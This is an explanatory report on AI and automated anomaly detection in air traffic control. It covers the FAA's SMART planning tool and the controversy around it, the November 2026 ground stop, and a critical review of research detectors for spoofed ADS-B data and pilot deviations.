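# Can AI detect and diagnose abnormal situations reliably enough for air traffic control?

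## What is automated in air traffic control today, and what counts as an abnormal situation?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart on the ground at airports and in the air. Controllers watch a display of aircraft positions, decide who goes where and in what order, and instruct pilots, mostly by voice over the radio. For decades, computers have drawn the display, passed flight details from one controller to the next, and sounded a warning when two aircraft are about to come too close. People still do most of the work of detecting abnormal situations and diagnosing their causes.

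In this report, an anomaly is a departure from expected traffic, weather, data or equipment behaviour, whether or not it is dangerous. Whether software can take over more of the work of detecting and diagnosing anomalies became a public argument in the United States in September 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, began using an AI planning tool around Washington. Much of that argument depended on who in the system does which job.

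### Who does what

Tower controllers clear aircraft to taxi, take off and land, and still do much of this by looking out of the window. Approach controllers handle the busy airspace around large airports, where they line up arrivals and direct departures. En-route controllers handle high-altitude traffic from 22 regional centers in the US. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team handles each sector. All of these controllers must maintain separation, the minimum lateral or vertical distance between aircraft. En route in the US, that is usually five nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. Nearer to an airport, three nautical miles laterally is often enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft.

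Traffic managers look hours ahead for airports and sectors that will have more flights than they can take, and then reroute flights, delay them or hold them on the ground. Unlike controllers, they don't talk to pilots or separate aircraft. Some work at the regional centers and others at the FAA's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. Software has advised them for a long time. For example, NASA developed the Traffic Management Advisor, a planning aid that helped them and the en-route controllers manage arrivals into busy terminal areas. Airline dispatchers plan each flight with its pilots. They would also handle any route change the FAA proposed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

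Technicians and engineers, some employed by the FAA and some by contractors, keep the radars, radios and data lines running. The FAA pays L3Harris, the largest of these contractors, roughly $1 billion to sustain its telecommunications network. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford confirmed this figure in testimony. A technician's mistake at a remote site can blank a controller's screen.

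### How a flight reaches the screen

Before an airliner flies from Atlanta to Washington, the airline files a flight plan with the FAA that lists the callsign, aircraft type, route, requested altitude and departure time. FAA computers assign the flight a four-digit code, and the pilots enter it into the transponder, a device on an aircraft or vehicle that sends its identity and other data, either in reply to a signal or as a broadcast.

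Once an aircraft is airborne, several sensors detect it at the same time. Primary radar sends out pulses and times the echoes to measure the aircraft's distance and bearing, but it can't identify the aircraft. Secondary radar sends a query, and the aircraft's transponder replies with its code and the altitude from the aircraft's own instruments. A long-range radar takes around twelve seconds to turn once and an airport radar around five, so a radar position can be several seconds old before it is updated. With ADS-B, aircraft broadcast their own position, usually derived from satellite navigation, about once a second, and ground stations receive it without having to send a query.

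Tracking software at the control facility merges these reports into one track, estimates the aircraft's speed and direction, and uses the code to match the track to the flight plan. The controller's display shows the aircraft as a symbol beside a small block of text with its callsign, altitude and speed. Traffic managers use the same data. According to the FAA, their new system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), combines flight plans, airline schedules and live position updates to estimate current and future traffic.

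Much of the data on a controller's screen comes from the aircraft itself, including its altitude and, with ADS-B, its position. An error on board therefore reaches the controller unless radar or another independent sensor reveals it. Controllers give most instructions by voice. They often type a newly assigned altitude into the system, but may not enter a heading that will last only two minutes. If the software has no record of an instruction, it has nothing to compare the aircraft's path with, so it can't distinguish a correct turn from a wrong one.

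### The safety nets

Four safety nets are in common use. Each is an automatic function that warns of imminent danger after normal control has failed to prevent it.

- Short-term conflict alert projects pairs of tracks forward, typically by up to a couple of minutes, and warns the controller if two aircraft will pass closer than a set distance.
- Minimum safe altitude warning compares an aircraft's height and projected path with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. It warns the controller when the aircraft is too low.
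- Runway surface alerts follow aircraft and vehicles on the ground at airports that have the necessary sensors, and sound in the tower when, for example, an aircraft is about to land on an occupied runway.
- Airborne collision avoidance works in the cockpit and needs no ground system. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates the time to closest approach, and instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and pilots must normally follow it even against a controller's instruction.

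All four use fixed rules. Engineers set the thresholds, and the same inputs always give the same output, which makes the behaviour easier to test and approve. ACAS X, the newer generation of airborne collision avoidance, is the closest to an exception. Its designers used a computer to work out the best advice for a huge number of encounters, based on a statistical model of how aircraft move, and stored the results in a table. But they did this before the equipment went into service, and the table does not change in flight. None of the four uses machine learning in the usual sense, where a program derives its behaviour from patterns in past data.

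A fixed rule covers only the danger its designers had in mind, so an aircraft can fly a bizarre route well clear of terrain and other traffic without setting off any of these alerts.

### Four kinds of abnormal situation

It helps to sort abnormal situations by where the trouble starts.

The most obvious abnormal situations involve aircraft behaviour. For example, a pilot might climb through the assigned altitude, turn left instead of right, line up with the wrong runway, or stop answering the radio. Radio silence can have causes ranging from a mistuned radio to an unconscious crew, which call for very different responses.

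Weather is the most frequent kind of abnormal situation. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports an example that Bedford gave Congress in December 2026. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport in Washington had to divert.

Equipment failure covers radars, radios, computers and the lines between them. On 21 September 2026 a circuit blew at the FAA facility in Philadelphia that also handles traffic for Newark. When staff tried to switch to the backup line, they found that a construction crew had accidentally cut it, according to WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Either fault alone would probably have been a nuisance, but together they left the facility without the line it needed, and the FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast, including at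 Kennedy and LaGuardia.

False or corrupted data is a difficult kind of abnormal situation because all the equipment may be working. Someone can jam a signal by drowning it in noise, or spoof it by sending a counterfeit in its place. A satellite navigation receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal computes a wrong position, which the aircraft then broadcasts over ADS-B in a correctly formatted message. In a September 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in how the FAA manages such threats. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the GAO warned that attackers could exploit weak authentication and data protection and raise the risk of accidents. A Transportation Department official replied that the FAA was strengthening its risk assessment.

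Real events can fall into more than one of these categories. Bedford's storm was both a weather problem and a data problem, because the picture planners relied on was out of date. Jamming is an attack, but on the ground it may look just like a broken receiver.

### Detection, diagnosis and response

Detection means noticing an anomaly. Diagnosis means working out its cause. Response is whatever people or machines do about the anomaly. These steps often happen in a different order, as they did in the nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026.

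The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the outage at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Controllers detected the problem when radar and radio signals began cutting in and out on primary and backup lines, and their reports eventually covered 17 of the 22 regional centers, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. The FAA halted departures across the country for about four hours. By 8 p.m., the day's disruptions included more than 10,000 delayed flights and 5,000 cancellations, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). At that stage, officials could say little publicly except that it was a telecommunications outage and that they had no indication of an attack.

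The diagnosis took far longer. Bedford gave Congress a preliminary root cause on 1 December, nearly three weeks later. A contractor's technician had tried and failed to install a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He came back on 13 November and had trouble again, because the main fiber line had a fault he didn't know about, but he eventually forced the installation through. The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread until they overwhelmed older routers that carry radar and radio traffic. L3Harris instead emphasized an incompatibility between two types of router, compounded by a recent upgrade from copper to fiber. The two accounts overlap, but they would lead an engineer to fix different things first.

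The FAA could stop traffic without knowing any of this, because a ground stop is a sensible response to almost any loss of radar and radio. It is also probably the most disruptive one. A quick diagnosis can allow a smaller response. If engineers had traced the flood to one site within minutes, they might have cut off just that site. There had been hints of a problem, since the first attempt at El Dorado had failed and another new router, in Texas, had malfunctioned a few weeks earlier. Bedford called the underlying weakness "a dormant vulnerability" and said he was surprised that one device in a remote place could set off such a cascade.

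Judging an automatic detector takes a few more terms. A miss is a real anomaly for which the system raises no alarm. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the condition it reports does not exist. Precision is the share of alarms that are true:

precision = true alarms ÷ all alarms

If a detector raises 50 alarms in a month and 20 of them are for real anomalies, its precision is 40%. Precision does not measure how many anomalies the detector missed. It might have caught all the real anomalies that month or only a tenth of them. Because real anomalies are rare, even a detector that seldom errs can produce mostly false alarms.

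A nuisance alert is correct by its rule but of no use to the controller, for example because the situation is already under control. An alert might sound for two converging aircraft when the controller turned one of them away ten seconds earlier. Strictly counted, this is a true alarm, so a system can have high precision and still annoy controllers. Diagnosis needs a separate score, because a program can correctly detect that something is wrong with a radar feed but misidentify the problem.

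### SMART, the FAA's AI planning tool

The most prominent AI in American air traffic control is SMART, a tool for traffic managers that Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, built under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing systems, forecasts traffic from schedules, weather and airport capacity, and recommends routes and departure times. The FAA also writes that SMART finds "potential conflicts", by which it means mismatches of schedule, route and capacity that might otherwise come to light when a flight is already at the gate or taxiing. This is a broader category than predicted losses of separation.

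Davis notes in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports that the company behind SMART already supplies airline dispatchers with a similar product, Flyways AI, which Alaska Airlines and others use.

People review each recommendation at several stages before any aircraft changes course. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward suggestions to the Command Center, which sends them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to act. Airlines can also accept or refuse a reroute. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, published at the launch, quotes the FAA as saying that staff review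 all recommendations and that local leaders can "accept or pass on" them.

SMART launched on 21 September 2026, the day of the cut cable, covering Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented it as a solution to delays, and FedScoop reported that it isn't meant to improve safety. Bedford said that on the first day it was producing "subtle trajectory changes" and weather advisories for the Command Center. Of the four kinds of abnormal situation, SMART clearly deals with weather, by forecasting it. The FAA has not publicly described it as watching for a straying aircraft, a failing radar or a false position report.

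Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for its suspension the same day. In the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". He wrote that he had learned nobody consulted controllers on the design or trained them on the tool before it went live, and that controllers had heard it could adjust schedules and possibly routes. He wanted it suspended until controller feedback and independently verified stress testing had shown it to be safe. The January 2025 collision between an airliner and a military helicopter near the airport, which killed 67 people, was clearly part of his concern.

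The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, was more reserved than either side. It told NPR, in a report that WBOI carried, that it had no part in the design, testing or implementation of SMART and so "cannot speak to its effect on the air traffic control workforce at this time". By November it had also told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that new technology should complement controllers' training and professional judgment, not replace them.

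Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, replied that the critics misunderstood the tool. "This is not about automating air traffic control," he told NPR in the interview that KUNR published. He said that the tool is for traffic managers, that the human operator makes every decision, and that much of the scepticism comes from people who haven't seen the software. Speaking for the government, Duffy and Bedford also said that humans control the airspace and the tool gives them better information.

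Beyer's description of a system that "holds Americans' lives in its hands" goes too far. If the FAA and the developer describe the tool accurately, a bad suggestion has to get past several people, and even then a controller is still keeping the aircraft apart. But a reroute moves flights from one sector into another, and the controller who works the second sector has to handle them. A tool that plays no part in separating aircraft can therefore still change how busy controllers are and which aircraft they handle. So it is reasonable to ask whether anyone consulted or trained them, whoever makes the final decision.

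*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, he still co-led a letter from more than two dozen House Democrats asking the FAA to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed a safety risk assessment and signed the document, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data, or during an outage. They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and which measurements would decide whether the planned 90-day evaluation had succeeded.

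The following week, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO to investigate. They raised the possibility that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", as quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. "Hallucination" usually refers to chatbots inventing facts and is a poor term for a forecasting model's errors, but such a model can still give high confidence to a wrong forecast of where a storm will be at four o'clock.

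The FAA did not pause, and on 10 November, 50 days into the 90-day period, it extended SMART to all 22 regional centers. According to the agency, 180 flights had by then changed route with the tool's help, and the average saving for each was 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. According to Davis, the Transportation Department said that phased testing, employee training and assessments came before the expansion beyond Washington. This does not settle Beyer's complaint about training before the launch. Delta Air Lines, which supports SMART, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that on 4 November SMART reroutes around weather were accepted for 29 of its flights in Atlanta, and that FAA facilities in the area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

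The FAA's total is small, at fewer than four flights a day. If Delta's count is comparable, one day of bad weather in one city accounts for about a sixth of the total. The 86% acceptance rate shows that local managers found most of the suggestions reasonable, but not how often the underlying forecasts were right or what would have happened to the same flights without the tool. The published savings figures come from the agency that bought the tool.

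The ground stop came three days after the expansion and led to speculation that SMART was to blame. Air Space Intelligence denied any connection within hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA also ruled SMART out because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The router explanation is consistent with that. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They said they had yet to receive substantive proof that the FAA validated SMART before expanding it nationwide, asked what safeguards would keep traffic moving if the software failed, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

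At the hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, and that it had expanded the tool because aviation companies and other users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He suggested that its weather predictions could have helped planners route the 19 diverted flights around the storm, but he offered no test of that. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, was not persuaded by the assurance that controllers' procedures had not changed. If that were true, he said, the aviation unions would be saying so too, and "we are hearing the opposite". Hank Johnson, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and kept the tool apart from controllers' systems, but MeriTalk reported that he named no specific benchmark.

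## How do systems detect anomalies in flight data, and how well do they score?

Many of the scores published for flight-data anomaly detectors are above 90%, but it is hard to find out what they measure.

Every detector compares what an aircraft does or reports with an expectation, which may be a straight line, a collection of past flights, a model's prediction or the controller's instruction. The expectation used largely determines which anomalies the detector can find.

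### Extrapolating two tracks

Short-term conflict alert uses the simplest expectation, that each aircraft will keep its present speed and direction. The software takes the position of one aircraft relative to the other, r, and its relative velocity, v. From these it computes the time t until the two are closest, and the distance d between them at that moment:

t = −(r · v) ÷ (v · v)

d = |r + v t|

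The dot means multiplying the eastward parts together, multiplying the northward parts together, and adding the two results.

Suppose aircraft A flies east at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft B is at the same altitude, 14 miles east and 11 miles south of A, and flies north at the same speed. They are almost 18 miles apart. B's position relative to A, r, is (14, −11), and its relative velocity, v, is (−8, 8), so r · v is −200 and v · v is 128. The aircraft will be closest in 200 ÷ 128 = 1.56 minutes, or about 94 seconds. B will then be 1.5 miles east and 1.5 miles north of A, a distance of 2.1 miles. A system that warns of any distance under five miles within the next two minutes would sound an alert.

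Small errors grow with the length of the prediction. If the tracking software has B's direction wrong by three degrees, B's predicted position after 94 seconds is off by about 0.65 miles, and the alert is still correct. After ten minutes, the same error in direction puts the position off by 4.2 miles, nearly the whole separation minimum. Pilots also turn and level off, which a straight-line prediction doesn't account for. A fixed rule like this therefore works best when it predicts only a couple of minutes ahead.

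### Catching false positions with rules

Rules can also test whether the data is believable. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) looked for interference with satellite navigation in 607 million ADS-B reports from 8,015 aircraft over Northeast Asia. Volunteers' receivers collected the reports between December 2025 and February 2026.

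The method starts with a speed limit. If an aircraft's successive positions imply a speed above 650 metres per second (roughly 1,260 knots), far faster than any airliner flies, the software marks the report as a possible jump. This test can also flag correct positions, because the clocks in volunteers' receivers drift and a wrong time makes an aircraft appear to leap.

The next step therefore ignores time and looks only at the shape of the track. The software fits a smooth curve to about 100 neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leaving out the suspect one. It measures how far the suspect report lies from the curve and compares this with the same measurement for ordinary reports nearby. To stay flagged, the suspect report must also be unusually far from the report just before it. During the main period of interference, the speed test marked 54,309 reports. Of these, 50,510 lay on the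 aircraft's own track and another 734 failed the second check, so about 94% were false alarms and 3,065 remained.

Finally, the software looks for clusters of remaining anomalies that are close in location, altitude and time. A cluster must involve at least two aircraft, because a single aircraft reporting a wrong position may have a broken receiver. On 5 January 2026, 6 of the 14 aircraft that crossed an area in South Korea about 32 kilometres in radius showed anomalies, which points to a cause in the airspace.

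South Korean authorities had warned pilots about unreliable GPS in the Incheon region from 29 December to 31 January. Park and colleagues found no groups of anomalies in the four weeks before that period, 250 during it and 19 in the four weeks after. An earlier clustering method, given the same possible jumps, found 56, 47 and 30. Aircraft broadcast indicators of how good their own position data is, and these showed high quality for more than 99% of the confirmed anomalies in the warning period, so a monitor that relied on them would have missed nearly all of those anomalies.

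This is real interference, which is rare in this literature, and the timing is persuasive. But the warning covers five weeks without identifying individual events. Nobody knows how many times interference occurred, so the study can't give a miss rate, and nobody has confirmed each of the 250 groups. The study also analyzed stored data afterwards, not live data. A false position that drifts away slowly produces no jump, so it would pass the speed test.

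### Clustering past flights

A clustering method derives the expected behaviour from past flights. The developer converts each flight to the same format, for example 50 positions spaced evenly along the route, and defines a distance between any two flights, such as the average gap between matching positions. The software then groups flights that are close together. In density-based clustering, a common version, the developer chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A flight with enough neighbours inside the radius belongs to a cluster, and so do the flights within that radius. The software labels any flight outside every cluster as noise.

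A system can score how unusual a new flight is by measuring its distance from its nearest neighbours, the most similar past flights. If arrivals on a route usually follow paths within a mile of each other and today's flight averages nine miles from the closest of them, it scores nine. The method's main advantage is that it needs no examples of anomalies. It was well established by 2019, when Basora, Olive and Dubot surveyed anomaly detection in aviation.

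Ship tracking uses the same idea at a very large scale. In *STCAD*, Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues (2026) used a network similar to a language model to convert a year of ship tracks (billions of messages) into numerical summaries, which they then clustered. They treated it as a sign of an anomaly if a track fell outside every cluster or if the network reconstructed it badly.

Clustering works best on traffic that repeats itself. Brusset, Petit and colleagues (*V2TATC*, 2026) plotted a model's summaries of flights around San Francisco and found that airline flights formed tight, separate groups by phase of flight, while private and training flights merged into one continuous blob. A Cessna practising turns has no standard route to depart from, so a detector built on clusters will either flag such flights all the time or flag almost nothing they do.

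Detection is also difficult because a value can be normal in one place or time and abnormal in another. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, give the example of an aircraft at 10,000 feet, which can be normal on a domestic flight but strange over the middle of the Atlantic, where airliners cruise above 30,000 feet. They write that clustering works well for single odd values but has trouble with values that are odd only because of where or when they occur.

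### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses a stretch of flight data into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from them. Developers train it on normal flights only. Because the compressed version has little room, the network learns the patterns that normal flights share, and it tends to rebuild anything else badly. The usual measure is the mean squared error:

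error = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an original value, x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value, and n is the number of values in the stretch.

For example, an aircraft's altitude, speed and heading at one moment, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, might be 0.50, 0.80 and 0.30. The network rebuilds them as 0.48, 0.79 and 0.70, so the rebuilt heading is far from the original. The squared differences are 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.16, and their average is 0.0535.

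Whether that is an anomaly depends on the threshold. A common choice is the average error on normal data plus three standard deviations. If the error on normal data averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold is 0.05 and this moment triggers an alarm. *MAVFI* (2021), a study of small drones, instead set the threshold at the highest error seen in any fault-free run. This avoids false alarms on the training runs, but a single messy run can push the threshold very high.

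Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more anomalies. At 0.06, it misses the wrong heading in the example. Averaging can also hide an anomaly. If the stretch covers ten moments and the network rebuilds the other nine almost perfectly, the average error falls to about 0.005, a tenth of the original threshold.

Giving an autoencoder context, such as the phase of flight, can improve it. *DAE* (2021) introduced a version for ADS-B data with one encoder and several decoders. Ngamboé and colleagues describe a model of this type in which each decoder handles one phase of flight, so the network compares a descent with other descents and not with cruising. *DAE* tested its model on anomalies produced with a tool for altering recorded data, which has become the usual way of testing.

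### Sequence models and attacks on ADS-B

Other networks forecast an aircraft's next message from its recent ones, and a large gap between the forecast and the real message suggests an anomaly. Ngamboé and colleagues first trained their model this way and then added examples of attacks.

They studied an attacker who takes over the ADS-B radio channel, suppresses an aircraft's real messages and sends altered ones, with an error that starts small and grows. In their altitude attack, each message adds another 82 feet to the error. Their data had one update every ten seconds, so the reported altitude drifts by about 490 feet a minute, which would look like a gentle climb. After 13 updates, a little over two minutes, it is wrong by more than 1,000 feet, the entire vertical separation between two aircraft. They created similar attacks on speed, adding 1.9 knots per message, and on heading, adding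 one degree per message.

The recorded flights came from the OpenSky Network, whose receivers are run by volunteers, and the researchers split them into three sets from different days and times. They used the first set, which they left unaltered, to train the models to forecast. In the second set, they altered half of the flights in each training task, labeled which ones were altered, and trained four detectors, one for normal traffic and one for each type of attack. They used the third set to test the four detectors together. The system picks the category whose detector gives the highest output, so it also identifies the type of attack.

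They report F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of real anomalies that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the simplest task, separating genuine from altered messages, an autoencoder scored 0.891 and a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.889. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.920. The best result, 0.982, came from an xLSTM, a newer network that processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps. On the full task, which included all the attack types, the xLSTM scored 0.989 and the transformer 0.943.

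The gap between the autoencoder and the xLSTM may partly reflect their training. The autoencoder was trained without any attacks, while the xLSTM was trained on labelled examples of the attacks in the test, including the same slope of 82 feet per message. It may have learned that particular slope. The autoencoder's published false alarm rate is also hard to believe. It is 0.012, lower than the xLSTM's 0.018, but the autoencoder's precision and recall on balanced data imply a rate of about 0.11.

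A fairer test is an attack that the model was not trained on. For this test, the researchers briefly froze an aircraft's reported position and set its speed to zero. The xLSTM's F1 fell to 0.910 and the transformer's to 0.832. These scores are still respectable, but an airliner stopping in mid-air is an obvious anomaly, and a model should ideally score higher on it than on a slow drift.

The xLSTM also took 7.26 seconds to produce an answer, compared with 2.1 for the transformer. Ngamboé and colleagues note that this delay is within the range of radar update times but consider it too slow for crowded airspace. Their code wasn't optimised for speed, so this may be the easiest of the problems to fix.

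### Comparing what was said with what was flown

None of the methods so far uses the controller's spoken instructions, so a correct turn can look like an anomaly. Brusset and colleagues predicted the next four positions of aircraft around San Francisco from the previous ten, with about 27 seconds between positions. Their model's typical error was 1.5 kilometres in position, 580 feet in altitude and 42 degrees in heading. They explain that a forecast from surveillance data cannot anticipate an instruction that the controller is about to give. A detector that relied on this forecast would have to tolerate very large heading errors or flag ordinary turns.

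Two studies from 2026 bring in the radio. They take quite different routes.

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines AI with fixed rules. Speech recognition turns the radio call into text, and a language model turns the text into a structured record, such as "controller, descend, AZA545, flight level 120". The software matches the callsign to an aircraft in the ADS-B data. Ordinary program code then checks rules with deadlines. For example, the pilot of AZA545 must read the instruction back within 30 seconds, and ADS-B must then show the aircraft descending. If the 30 seconds run out, the monitor reports which rule failed and the observations it used.

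In a test on real traffic, people who hadn't seen the monitor's output listened to recordings of the busiest hour of each of three days at Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania, compared them with the ADS-B tracks and marked every violation. They found 12, mostly involving readbacks. With its best language model, the monitor had a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.85, which works out to 11 of the 12 violations caught and three false alarms.

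These are some of the most trustworthy labels in the field, but there are so few that one more miss would have lowered recall to 0.83. The best language model took about 1.6 seconds for a typical radio call, and Luvini and colleagues recommend it for reviewing recordings. For live use they suggest a smaller model that takes 0.3 seconds. With that model, the monitor caught 8 of the 12 violations and raised six false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.62.

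They also built 1,495 artificial situations by taking real events and changing one thing, such as removing a readback or making it half a second late. The monitor classified every one correctly. This is a useful check that the code does what the rules require, but the situations start from clean, structured records, so the test doesn't cover errors caused by garbled radio calls. On a real frequency, a readback that the software fails to transcribe looks the same as one the pilot never gave.

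The researchers also tested the monitor on replays of two fatal accidents. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one aircraft's collision avoidance equipment told the crew to climb while the controller told them to descend. They descended, and the collision killed 71 people. The monitor reported the contradiction 31 seconds before impact. In the 2006 Comair crash at Lexington, Kentucky, the crew took off from a runway that was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The monitor reported the wrong runway 19 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was already accelerating. The researchers reconstructed the data for both replays from the official investigation reports. The Überlingen data included the state of the cockpit equipment, which a live monitor would have to receive or infer from the aircraft's movements.

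Brusset and colleagues use two trained networks instead of rules. One converts a radio call into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for about six minutes of an aircraft's track. Training makes the two lists more similar when the call and the track belong to the same aircraft, and less similar when they don't. They collected radio calls from eight frequencies over four days in February 2026 and paired them with tracks by looking for callsigns in the automatic transcripts, which produced 52,285 pairs.

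In a test, the system received a radio call and had to pick the matching track from 5,229 candidates. It ranked the right one first 23.5% of the time and in the top ten 72.6% of the time. Random guessing would rank it first about 0.02% of the time, so the networks have learned a connection between speech and movement. When the system was wrong, it usually chose another aircraft from the same airline in the same sector.

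Brusset and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a call and a track that end up far apart could reveal a pilot who isn't following an instruction. In one way this should be easier than the matching task, because the controller names the aircraft and the system has to check only one track. But a system that confuses similar flights in the same sector would probably miss small differences, and a turn to the wrong heading can be one. The track also includes about two minutes of flight after the call, so the comparison currently comes too late for the alerts controllers need most.

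### What the scores are scores of

The studies differ more in their tests than in their methods.

| Study | Anomalies | Source of the labels | Data | New to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Real interference, not confirmed case by case | Dates of an official warning | Recorded | One region, one winter; no trained network |
| Ngamboé and colleagues | Injected into real flights | The researchers' own alterations | Recorded | Different days and times; one new attack |
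| Luvini and colleagues | 12 real violations | People who hadn't seen the output | Recorded | One airport; speech model tuned on other recordings |
| Brusset and colleagues | None tested | Automatic callsign matching | Recorded | Same four days, same region |

None of these studies ran a system live in a control room or compared results between seasons. A model trained on February traffic around San Francisco, for example, has no training data from the region's summer fog.

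Researchers who inject anomalies know exactly where each one starts and can vary its size to find the smallest one that the detector catches. They can also make thousands of them, whereas staging that many real attacks would be unethical. But the test covers only the kinds of anomaly the researchers thought of. A program that adds 82 feet to each message produces a perfectly regular drift, and the errors from a real attacker or a failing altimeter may be less regular. When the same program makes both the training and test examples, a high score may only show that the network has learned to recognise that program's output.

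Real anomalies take a long time to collect and label. The three hours at Allegheny County produced four violations an hour, so a modest test set of 300 would require careful listening to 75 busy hours of recordings. Most of those 300 would again be readback problems. Wrong-runway takeoffs are so rare that listening at one airport is unlikely to produce a useful number of them, however long it continues. Recordings are also hard to get. Luvini and colleagues knew of only two public collections that pair controllers' speech with recoverable aircraft data, a shortage they attribute to legal and regulatory limits.

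*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control* (Rodrigues and Creen, 2026) used a fully synthetic dataset to train models that forecast safety incidents from controller workload, weather, staffing and similar conditions. The best model reached an AUC of 0.93, though only on synthetic data.

AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case with an incident a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two incidents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three quiet periods score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the incident scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

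The measure describes only how well the model ranks cases. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, and it doesn't fall when incidents become rarer, even though a smaller share of alarms are then true. The same model's average precision, which accounts for false alarms among the top-ranked cases, was only 0.61.

The bigger problem is that the study used no real incidents. Rodrigues and Creen wrote a program that generated the workload, the weather and the incidents, and the model learned the relationships in that program. They made the data realistic by linking high workload and bad weather to higher risk, so the model could be expected to find the same link. When it did, they counted this agreement with safety theory in the model's favour. They also estimate that the model may prevent 10 to 15 missed accidents per 1,000 controller sessions, which is far more accidents than any real facility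 has.

To its credit, the paper clearly labels its data as synthetic, publishes the data with the code, and states that true validation needs operational logs or safety-event databases. The 0.93 shows that the software works on data of this kind, but it isn't evidence of how well AI can forecast danger in a real control room.

### Unusual and dangerous are different things

Even with perfect labels, most of these detectors measure how unusual something is. Controllers need to know whether it is dangerous.

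A harmless deviation can have a much larger reconstruction error than a dangerous one, because the error squares the difference between the expected and actual positions. For example, an airliner might swing 40 nautical miles off its usual route to avoid a thunderstorm, with the controller's approval and no other traffic nearby. Another might line up with the wrong one of two parallel runways, 750 feet (about 0.12 nautical miles) to the side of where it should be. If the network expected the usual route in both cases, the harmless detour contributes around 100,000 times as much to the position error as the potentially fatal approach. No single threshold on that score can flag the second aircraft without also flagging the first.

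Bad data can also get a higher anomaly score than dangerous flying. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020) shows a track from FAA traffic data that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and concludes that noise in the data feed probably caused the failure. The recorded track was abnormal, but the aircraft may have been flying normally.

The reverse error, in which a hazard gets a low score because it is common, is harder to notice. If many flights in the training data cut the same corner too close to high ground, the network learns to reconstruct that path accurately, and the next flight to take it gets a low score. Minimum safe altitude warning, which uses a fixed map of the terrain, would still raise an alert if the aircraft flew low enough.

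One remedy is to include more of the controller's knowledge in the software's definition of normal flight. An approach to the left runway looks normal unless the software has a record that the controller cleared the aircraft for the right one. Work on radio calls is therefore promising, although its tests have been small. Another remedy is to use an anomaly score only to choose which aircraft to examine more closely, and then to answer the traditional question of where each one will be in two minutes and what else will be there.

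## Can controllers rely on alarms, and catch what the system misses?

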